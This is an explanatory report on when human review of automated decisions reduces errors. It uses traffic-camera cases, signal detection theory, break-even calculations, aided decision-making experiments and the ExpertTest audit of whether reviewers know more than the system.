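# When human review adds information to AI decisions and when it is only a formality

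## What a human reviewer can add to an automated decision

In human review of an automated decision, a person, called the reviewer, looks at what a computer system has decided, predicted or produced and may approve, change or reject it. Police forces have someone check a traffic camera's output before issuing a fine, and hospitals have someone check the output of scan-reading software before making a diagnosis. Laws increasingly require such review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The automated judgment is the system's output before anyone has acted on it, and to override the judgment is to change or reject it.

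The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human reviewer does not in itself ensure better outcomes, though people usually add one for that reason. It also warns that a reviewer's mere presence is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful results.

### Four outcomes of a review

In Queensland, Australia, an image-recognition system checks photographs of drivers for hand-held phones and unfastened seatbelts. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the system made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and flagged 2.7 million, about 1.3 per cent, as possible offences. Staff at the company that runs the cameras reviewed these and sent 137,000 to the state's revenue office. Two people there check every case, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

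An automated decision might be that a driver committed an offence. That decision is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either confirms or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judgment is wrong (no offence) | Error caught | Error missed |
| Automated judgment is correct (offence) | Correct judgment wrongly overridden | Correct judgment confirmed |

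The company's staff rejected about 95 per cent of the flags. The audit does not separate correct rejections from mistaken ones, but it is hard to believe that most of the roughly 2.5 million rejected flags were real offences. The review almost certainly prevented a great many wrongful fines compared with fining everyone the system flagged.

In a Dutch case, human review failed to catch an error. In late 2023 Tim Hanssen received a €380 fine for using a phone at the wheel when, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*, he was scratching his head. Under the police procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee approves or rejects every possible violation that the camera system stores. Boing Boing's *Man fined for scratching his head* (2024) repeats a report that a person had examined the photograph and confirmed the fine.

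Wrong overrides are harder to notice. A driver who was on the phone but isn't fined has no reason to complain, and the Dutch police delete the data on rejected violations immediately, so nobody can later count the mistaken rejections. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases also cannot catch offences that the system missed. In Queensland, this left 205.7 million assessments that reviewers could not check.

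### Where an improvement can come from

A reviewer can improve on an automated judgment by having information the system lacks, interpreting the same material differently, or better understanding what the decision is for.

A human reviewer can add side information, which means relevant facts that are missing from the system's inputs. A column in Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication on clinical trials, describes a trial site with a low rate of reported adverse events (harm to patients during the trial). The monitoring system classes the low rate as good performance. The reviewer knows that the site recently changed investigators and that overworked staff there had been under-recording symptoms, so the reviewer takes the low rate as a sign of missing reports and can order an audit. The system could not have made this correction by processing its existing inputs better.

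Camera reviewers have little of this kind to draw on. In Queensland, software crops the photographs to protect privacy before the company's staff see them, so these reviewers see less than the camera recorded. They can therefore help only if they make different mistakes from the software when looking at the same picture. Hanssen suggested that the Dutch system's training data might include few or no photographs of people with an empty hand at the ear, in which case a hand near the ear could be enough to trigger a flag. A human reviewer has seen plenty of people scratch their heads and should not share that weakness, although the person who checked this photograph made the same mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists better judgment of individual or unusual cases among the benefits that people expect from a reviewer.

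Review can reduce errors if the reviewer and the system make different mistakes, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose each, working alone, would be wrong on 10 of the same 100 yes-or-no cases. If both are wrong on the same 10, they never disagree and the review changes nothing. If they are wrong on entirely different cases, they disagree on 20, and exactly one of them is right in each. A reviewer who always confirms the system's decision ends with 10 errors, as does one who always insists on their own view. Tossing a coin over each disagreement also gives 10 on average. The number of errors falls only if the reviewer can tell, better than chance, in which disagreements the system is wrong.

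Finally, a reviewer can consider whether the system is pursuing the right aim. A system optimises the target its designers gave it, but the people the decision serves may want something else. In an Oxford Internet Institute (2026) podcast, Oxford researcher Johann Laux gave the example of a system that predicts whether someone will commit a crime and may raise their risk score because they live in a high-crime neighbourhood. Even if the score is statistically accurate, Laux said, we might find it unfair to the individual and want a person to intervene. Sterz and colleagues report the same expectation, that people are better than AI systems at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision. A reviewer needs no extra facts about the case to do this, but does need to know what the affected people want. Reviewers who substitute their own preferences don't add this information.

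### When review is a formality

A review step is a formality if decisions are no better than they would have been without it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

Even a conscientious reviewer can be a formality. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions: they have the power to change the outcome, they know enough about the situation, they are in control of their own actions, and they want to reduce the risk. Being conscientious meets only the last condition. A reviewer may have what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation ignores by default. The job may also be so uneventful that no normal person could keep their mind on it, as in the paper's example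 of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Even a bored reviewer who glances at each case for two seconds improves the decisions if they stop one absurd fine a week and leave the correct ones alone. Frequent overrides are weak evidence that a reviewer helps, since someone who overrides correct judgments as often as wrong ones can make the decisions worse. A review step that used to help can also become a formality without any change in the reviewers, if the system improves until the only mistakes left are ones they would make too.

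Human review may still be worth keeping even if it does not reduce errors. Sterz and colleagues name accountability and human autonomy among the aims that oversight could serve besides reducing risk. Australia's national AI principles, which the Queensland auditors reproduce, list accountability and contestability (a person's ability to challenge an outcome) separately from reliability. Someone facing a fine may reasonably want a human to answer for it and to hear their side, even if the error rate stays the same. Accuracy figures do not measure this. An organisation that keeps human review for this reason should say so and should not present the reviewer as a check on errors.

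### Better than whom?

Researchers who pool experiments on people working with AI distinguish augmentation, in which the person and system together do better than the person alone, from synergy, in which they do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues rank synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above taking over when a system fails and spotting its errors, because the reviewer must correct wrong outputs and also leave good ones unchanged.

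Whether review appears to help can depend on whether its results are compared with those of the person alone or the system alone. Suppose a person working alone decides 75 per cent of cases correctly, the system alone 90 per cent, and the person reviewing the system's output 85 per cent. This counts as augmentation because the result is ten points better than the person alone, but removing the review would raise accuracy by five points. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would reach 90 per cent and score higher on augmentation than one who tried, so the augmentation test is of no use for deciding whether to have a reviewer.

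Augmentation is a sensible measure when a person will make the decision anyway and the question is whether to give them software. Where the system could act alone, the person and system together have to beat the unreviewed system. Synergy requires this and also requires them to beat the person alone, which matters when the person is better than the system. If the person alone scores 95 per cent, the system 90 and the pair 93, the review is more than a formality, but accuracy would be highest if the person decided without the system. Paying people to make every decision may be too expensive, though, as it would be for 208 million assessments of drivers.

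### Telling good judgment from readiness to object

Two rates measure how a reviewer handles the cases in the table above. The catch rate is the share of wrong automated judgments that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones overridden. Both are necessary, because a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100 per cent by overriding every judgment.

Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, turns these two rates into separate measures of skill and caution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains it with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. In review, each case gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that the automated judgment is wrong. Wrong judgments give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so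 a correct judgment sometimes looks suspicious and a wrong one sometimes looks fine. Plotted by strength, the impressions from correct and wrong judgments form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes are equally wide. The reviewer overrides a judgment when the impression exceeds the criterion, which is how much evidence of error the reviewer requires. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong judgments from right ones, however ready they are to object.

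To get d′ from the rates, one uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (in a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV). A share of 50 per cent gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller ones negative numbers. Then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate).

Take a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of correct judgments. Put the peak of the curve for correct judgments at 0. Ten per cent of that curve lies above the criterion, so the criterion stands at 1.28. Eighty per cent of the curve for wrong judgments lies above the same point, so its peak must be 0.84 further up. The distance between the peaks is

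d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

Researchers usually state the criterion as its distance c from the midpoint between the peaks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the formula, which in this report's terms is c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]. (The encyclopedia omits the minus sign, although its own worked example requires it.) Here c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The positive value means this reviewer leans slightly towards confirming.

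A reviewer with the same eye for errors can produce very different rates by moving the criterion:

| Evidence required before overriding | Catch rate | False-override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 95% | 31% | 2.12 | −0.56 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| A lot | 50% | 2% | 2.12 | 1.06 |

Telling reviewers to be stricter with the system moves them up this table. They catch more errors but also override more correct decisions, and they get no better at telling the two apart. Improving that ability, which d′ measures, takes something such as better information or more skill. At a d′ of 0, reviewers override correct decisions at the same rate as errors, so their overrides are no better than random.

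Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* makes this point about software that flags errors in dispensed pills. A false alarm is a minor disruption, while a missed error can give a patient the wrong medicine, so flagging readily is worth the extra false alarms. The same reasoning applies to a person who checks a machine.

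Calculating d′ requires a reviewer to judge both wrong and correct outputs, since one who objects to all of 25 wrong outputs may be excellent or may object to everything. Small samples often produce rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which have no finite z value. The usual correction is to move the rate by half a case, so that 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 98 per cent. The measure can also mislead if the two curves differ in width.

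An automated judgment can change which mistakes people make while the total stays about the same. In an experiment by Benk and Miller, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked unaided, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. However, people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, and their criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's. Participants were looking for themes rather than errors by the system, so the result does not show that recommendations make reviewers miss more errors.

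### When the error is unfairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. A reviewer may fail through low sensitivity, because they cannot tell a faulty output from a sound one, or through response bias (the criterion), because they see signs of a fault and do not report it. The paper is conceptual and groups the possible influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, describes measuring sensitivity and response bias in people's judgments of discrimination as a first step beyond such conceptual uses of the theory.

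For inaccuracy, the four outcomes are easy to fill in once someone establishes whether the driver held a phone. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out, one must first choose a standard. Laux gives the example of crime prediction. Suppose a reviewer lowers the score of a man whom the system rated as high-risk because of his address. If fairness means judging people on their own conduct, the reviewer has caught an error. If it means only that scores match actual crime rates, the same change may be a wrong override. Two auditors using different standards could therefore count the same records correctly and still report different catch rates for the same reviewer.

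Some standards also cannot be checked by looking at a single case. Checking whether a system treats two groups equally requires comparing many decisions, so Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who look at aggregate data over days or weeks. Even an attentive, well-trained reviewer who sees one file at a time could have almost no sensitivity to that kind of error.

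## Calculating what review does to the error rate

Whether review reduces errors depends on the error base rate, which is the share of automated judgments that are wrong before review, as well as on the reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate. A reviewer who overrides 5 per cent of correct judgments adds few errors if the system is usually wrong, but many if it is nearly always right.

### Errors before and after review

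Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a driver was holding a phone, so that an override flips the answer. Let p be the error base rate, H the catch rate and F the false-override rate. Wrong judgments make up a share p of all cases, and the reviewer misses 1 − H of them. Correct judgments make up the other 1 − p, and the reviewer spoils F of them. Together these give

error rate after review = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F.

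Without review the error rate would be p. Review takes away pH and adds (1 − p)F, so it helps only if

pH > (1 − p)F.

The two sides are equal when p = F/(F + H), which is the break-even point.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct judgments. Here is what happens to 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and to 1,000 from a better one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time:

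| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 8 |
| Correct judgments wrongly overridden | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |

With the worse system, review cuts the error rate from 10 to 8.5 per cent. With the better system, the same reviewer raises it from 2 to 5.7 per cent. The reviewer still catches three errors in five, but the better system makes so few errors that the reviewer spoils more correct judgments than they fix wrong ones. Review breaks even when the system's own error rate is 5/65, or about 7.7 per cent.

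This harm is easy to overlook because the final error rate still falls, from 8.5 to 5.7 per cent, when an organisation replaces the worse system with the better one and keeps the reviewer. The organisation will not know that the rate could have been 2 per cent unless someone measures the better system's error rate without review.

Put more simply, review lowers the error rate if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, 60 of 105 overrides are right with the worse system and only 12 of 61 with the better one. An organisation can therefore test whether review lowers the error rate by finding the right answer in the overridden cases alone, without looking for the errors that the reviewer missed.

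The calculation holds H and F fixed as the system improves, which may overstate the benefit of review. If the better system makes only mistakes that are hard to see, and the catch rate drops to 40 per cent, the break-even point rises to 11 per cent. Review is also less likely to help when a decision has more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. If the reviewer in the table corrects only half of the errors they catch, review helps only when the system is wrong more than 14 per cent of the time.

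### How much evidence an override needs

This reviewer is fairly good at telling wrong judgments from right ones, with a sensitivity of d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. But they object too readily when reviewing the better system.

When the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, there are 49 correct judgments for every wrong one. Evidence must therefore be 49 times likelier to come from a wrong judgment than from a correct one just to make an error as probable as not. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least that strong. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general rule from signal detection theory. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

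evidence required = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error).

To turn 49 to 1 into a catch rate, one finds the point where the bell curve for wrong judgments is 49 times as high as the curve for correct ones. At a distance c above the midpoint between the peaks, the natural logarithm of this ratio is c × d′. The logarithm of 49 is 3.89, so c = 3.89/1.90 = 2.05. The peak for correct judgments lies half of d′, or 0.95, below the midpoint, so the criterion stands 3.00 above that peak. About 0.14 per cent of correct judgments look suspicious enough to cross it. The peak for wrong judgments is 1.10 below the criterion, and about 14 per cent of wrong judgments cross it. The error rate after review is then

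0.02 × 0.86 + 0.98 × 0.0014 = 1.86 per cent.

At best, then, this reviewer can prevent between one and two errors in every thousand cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, trying to catch more than 14 per cent of the system's errors would produce more errors overall, though a manager who saw that catch rate might call the reviewer negligent. The original rates of 60 and 5 per cent correspond to a criterion that requires evidence of less than 4 to 1, which would be right for a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time.

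### When one mistake costs more than the other

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If missing a wrongful fine is ten times as bad as letting an offender off, the evidence required falls from 49:1 to 4.9:1. The next table shows the best criterion for the same reviewer and a system that is still wrong 2 per cent of the time. Harm is the number of mistakes of each kind, weighted by how bad that kind is.

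| Cost of a missed error, relative to a false override | Evidence required | Catch rate | False-override rate | Error rate after review | Harm compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49 to 1 | 14% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7% less |
| 10 times | 4.9 to 1 | 54% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 36% less |
| 50 times | about 1 to 1 | 83% | 17% | 17% | 66% less |

In the last row, review increases the number of errors more than eightfold but still removes two-thirds of the harm. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it increases errors, provided that someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. Even the reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of correct decisions does more good than harm with the better system if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a false override.

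The harm from a reviewer's mistake depends on the final decision, so whether a missed error or a false override is worse can change with the system's output. When a camera system's output is "no offence", a missed error lets an offender off and a false override fines an innocent driver. A reviewer who sees both kinds of output should demand much more evidence before changing a "no offence" into a fine than before cancelling a fine.

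Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads fields from financial documents, derives a rule for deciding whether to review each field. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability that the field is wrong by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. With the worse system above, review lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, so an error must cost at least 67 times as much as a review. With the better system and the best criterion for equal costs, it must cost over 700 times as much. The paper treats the error rate after review as a single number to estimate, but notes that in practice the estimate may have to allow for differences in reviewers' skill and for errors that review introduces.

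*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a similar example, measured in minutes. A reviewer can check a draft with three figures for each of three companies. Looking up a figure takes 3 minutes, so checking all nine takes 27, and an error that escapes means 10 hours, or 600 minutes, of lost time. Checking everything saves time on average if the error rate stated to the reviewer exceeds 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it had a 60 per cent chance of doing so, the threshold would be 7.5 per cent. In the paper's tests, AI reviewers almost always checked either nothing or everything, and switched close to the break-even point. These results do not directly concern people.

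### What two judges could achieve together

The calculations so far take the reviewer's skill at spotting errors as given. Another calculation shows how good the decisions could be if the system and the person each assessed the case and someone combined their evidence perfectly. In this calculation, d₁ and d₂ measure how well each judge, working alone, can tell the two kinds of case apart, for example drivers with a phone from drivers without one.

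Suppose each judge forms an impression of how likely an offence is, and the combined score is a weighted sum of the two impressions with weights w₁ and w₂. The average score for offences exceeds the average for non-offences by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The score's standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂), where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions among cases of the same kind. It is high if the same photographs tend to mislead both judges. The combined sensitivity is the first quantity divided by the second. It is greatest when the weights are in proportion to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁, and it then equals

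√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)).

*Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) gives equations that relate a group's best possible performance to its size, its members' sensitivities and the correlation between their observations.

With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the combined sensitivity is 2.24 if the evidence is uncorrelated. If half of all drivers were offenders and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, that would lower the error rate from 15.9 per cent for the better judge alone to 13.2 per cent. The combined sensitivity falls to 2.07 at a correlation of 0.25 and to exactly 2.0 at 0.5, where the weaker judge's weight, d₂ − ρd₁, is zero and their impression adds nothing. Above 0.5 the combined sensitivity rises again, but only because the best weight turns negative. The score then uses the weaker judge's impression to estimate the noise that both judges share, and subtracts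 it. A real review process is unlikely to work this way, because it would have to count a person's suspicion as a reason to clear the driver.

The formula assumes that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of case, with the same correlation in each. It also assumes that both judges report how strong their impressions are and that whoever combines them knows the right weights. With equal weights instead, the pair above has a combined sensitivity of 2.12 if their evidence is uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 1.73, which is lower than the better judge's sensitivity alone.

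Many systems output only a yes or a no, without showing how strong the evidence is. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best result a person can reach with such a system if their evidence and the system's are uncorrelated. A system with a sensitivity of 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 1 reach only about 2.06 together. Two judges with a sensitivity of 1 each gain more, reaching about 1.3. An approximate formula for the combined sensitivity is √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3d₁d₂). Meyer and Kuchar also found that the gain exists only within a narrow range of trust. Someone who relies too little on a system much better than themselves does worse than the system alone, and someone who relies too much on a poor system does worse than they would without it.

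The error rate after review also depends on the system's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and its operator as two noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best detection and false-alarm rates, but in the model a different threshold was best for the alarm and operator together. In an invented example with 100 real offences, a strict camera threshold flags 60 of them and 40 innocent drivers, for a total of 80 errors. A loose threshold flags 80 offences and 120 innocent drivers, for a total of 140 errors. Reviewers then see only the flags, reject 90 per cent of the false ones and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the real ones. This leaves 47 errors with the strict threshold and 36 with the loose one. But the loose threshold also doubles the number of flags to review.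 If the extra work means that reviewers reject only 75 per cent of the false flags, the loose threshold leaves 54 errors, more than the strict one. Sorkin and Woods likewise advise taking the operator's workload into account when setting the alarm.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the gap between real and ideal performance. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 adults in Australia, people looked at images of random blue and orange dots, split 52 to 48, and decided which colour was more common. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with a simulated decision aid, which displayed its answer before the image appeared. The aid had a sensitivity of 3 and was right 93 per cent of the time, which participants knew. After every image, they learned whether they had been right.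 In the first and third experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, and in the third, participants won or lost points for each answer.

The aid reduced people's average error rate across the two kinds of mistake from about 15 or 16 per cent to about 10 per cent. But the aid alone had an error rate of only 7 per cent, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time. In this report's terms, the result was augmentation without synergy.

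Bartlett and McCarley compared the sensitivity that people reached with the aid against what various strategies would have achieved. The pooled results were:

| Comparison | People with the aid were |
|---|---|
| The same people alone | 0.54 better |
| Ideal weighting of both judges' graded evidence | 1.00 worse |
| Equal weighting of both judges' graded evidence | 0.92 worse |
| Ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no answers | 0.69 worse |
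| Leaving every decision to the better judge | 0.29 worse |
| Following the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 worse (possibly no difference) |
| Tossing a coin over each disagreement | 0.27 better |

An aid that is right 93 per cent of the time gives about 14 correct answers for each wrong one, so a participant should contradict it only when their own impression is about 14 times more likely if the opposite answer is correct. Because the aid's errors here were unrelated to what made an image hard for people, someone with a sensitivity of 2, roughly the participants' level, could have cut the error rate from 6.7 to 5.1 per cent by following this rule. Bartlett and McCarley think the most plausible account is that participants shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but on average only about half as far as they should have. Their data fit another account equally well, in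 which people settle disagreements at random and differ widely in how often they give way to the aid.

People who saw the strength of the aid's evidence gained no more than people who saw only its answer, and points made no clear difference either. A later study, Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, changed the format of the aid's output and also found no effect.

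People seem to miss most of the benefit that a good aid could give them. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time, and only the two more reliable ones improved people's performance. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task for 127 people. They fell furthest below ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most reason to rely on the aid. The study's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, derives the ideal by giving the person a separate criterion for each possible answer from the aid, as in the 14-to-1 rule. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and also found that people gave too little weight to good aids, and some weight to worthless ones.

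Experiments suggest that the problem extends from coloured dots to faces. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) had people decide whether two faces belonged to the same person and found that their performance with an aid came closest to the least efficient strategies it tested. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a face recognition system made the average participant more accurate, but not as accurate as the system alone. However, 46.3 per cent of participants equalled or beat the system, so some reviewers may be worth keeping even when the average reviewer is less accurate than the system. People who trusted the system improved more, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

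How much an aid can help also depends on the user's existing skill. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid significantly improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The evidence that the two groups gained different amounts was borderline.

These experiments are a limited guide to review at work, because checking the dots only meant glancing at a picture already on the screen. When checking takes ten minutes of reading, people may make the opposite mistake and accept the output without checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The dot experiments are better evidence about people who do look, form their own opinion and then have to decide how much weight to give it.

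People seem to find it easier to work with another person than with an automated aid. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people working with an aid whose sensitivity was 3 used the available evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people with a decision aid see the job as teamwork and so try to contribute, even when it would be best to leave the aid's answer alone. It recommends pairing people with decision aids only when the person's abilities and the aid's complement each other.

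## Testing whether the reviewer knows something the system does not

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system may still know something that the system doesn't, so comparing their accuracies cannot show whether the reviewer has anything to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example in which the outcome Y is a number that depends on two factors and some noise:

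Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm receives only X, and its best prediction of Y is simply X. The expert sees both factors but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1):

expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise.

In the paper's simulation, X lies between −2 and 2, U lies between −1 and 1, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling or shifting the expert's predictions to best fit the outcomes reduces their error only to 1.92.

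But this expert can improve the algorithm's predictions. Anyone who knows X can subtract sign(X) from the expert's prediction, which leaves sign(U) plus noise. Adding a quarter of that remainder to the algorithm's prediction lowers its squared error from 1.33 to 1.21. An expert who looked only at sign(X) would also be less accurate than the algorithm but could not improve its predictions. An auditor has to tell these two experts apart without a record of U.

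### Swapping the expert's judgments

Alur and colleagues start from a null hypothesis: given the system's inputs, the expert's judgment is independent of the outcome. In symbols,

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Ŷ is the expert's judgment. Under this hypothesis, among cases with the same inputs, knowing what the expert thought does not help to predict what happened. If the data contradict it, the expert has information that no algorithm could extract from those inputs, however sophisticated it was. The auditor doesn't need to pick a particular algorithm for comparison.

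Their procedure, ExpertTest, works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Calculate the loss from the expert's real judgments, for example the number of mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments and leave the inputs and outcomes as they were.
4. Calculate the loss again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000, and find the share of repetitions in which the loss was lower than the real one. Ties count as lower half the time. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

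If the null hypothesis is true, swapping the expert's judgments between two cases that look identical to the algorithm should make no systematic difference, so the real loss should be typical of the losses after swapping. If nearly every round of swapping makes the expert look worse, the expert was telling apart cases that the algorithm could not. In the simulation above, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94 per cent of runs at the usual 5 per cent threshold. When the researchers also matched the pairs on U, so that the expert knew nothing extra, the test gave a false alarm in 3 per cent of runs.

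To apply the test to a review step, one can treat whether the automated judgment was wrong as the outcome, and whether the reviewer overrode it as the expert's judgment. Two cases with identical inputs normally receive the same automated judgment. If that judgment was right for one case and wrong for the other, a reviewer with information beyond those inputs should tend to override it in the case where it was wrong.

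### Emergency-room patients who looked the same

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, combines nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 per cent of patients had an adverse outcome.

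| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold, 7, is 24 percentage points more accurate than the physicians, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. The gap seems to reflect the physicians' caution more than a difference in skill. Their ability to distinguish patients who would have an adverse outcome from those who would not, measured by d′, is z(0.99) − z(0.76), or about 1.6. For the threshold, d′ is z(0.73) − z(0.16), also about 1.6. These figures are rough because rounding has a large effect on d′ when a rate is near 100 per cent.

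Equal sensitivity doesn't show whether the physicians were using the same information as the score. For that, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics:

| Pairs | Swaps that increased mistakes | Swaps that reduced mistakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

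Most pairs are uninformative, because swapping the physicians' two decisions changes the number of mistakes only if they admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Among 500 pairs, 23 met both conditions, and in 21 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. Swapping the decisions in any of those 21 pairs would add one missed patient and one needless admission, so the result doesn't depend on how one weighs the two mistakes.

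The p-value for 100 pairs can be checked by hand. Only six pairs affect the result, and a coin toss decides whether each is swapped, so there are 64 equally likely outcomes. The swapped data have fewer mistakes than the real data in one of these, when the only swap is the one that reduces mistakes. They have the same number in six: when there are no swaps, or when the helpful swap is made with exactly one of the five harmful ones. Counting ties as half gives 1 + 3 = 4, and 4/64 is 0.0625, close to the reported 0.061. The same calculation for 500 pairs gives about 0.00002. The reported value was only "below 0.001" because the test used 1,000 rounds of swapping.

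The physicians therefore seem to have known something that the nine characteristics leave out. The test doesn't identify what it was. It could have been, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include this, and the patient's record may not either, but a physician can ask.

### When no two cases are identical

Pairs of cases with identical inputs are rare unless the inputs are few and coarse, and poor matches can make the test misleading. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who knew nothing beyond them. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test wrongly indicated every time that the expert had extra knowledge, because swapping judgments between dissimilar cases makes any competent expert look worse.

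Pairing identical inputs also cannot detect a reviewer who has the same photograph as the system but reads it better. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical inputs with inputs that look alike to every model one could feasibly use. They call a group of cases indistinguishable if, within the group, the predictions of every such model f are almost unrelated to the outcome:

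|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The method divides all cases into groups of this kind and checks whether the expert's judgment is related to the outcome within each group. If it is, a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment beats every model in the chosen class. Its squared error in that group is lower by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

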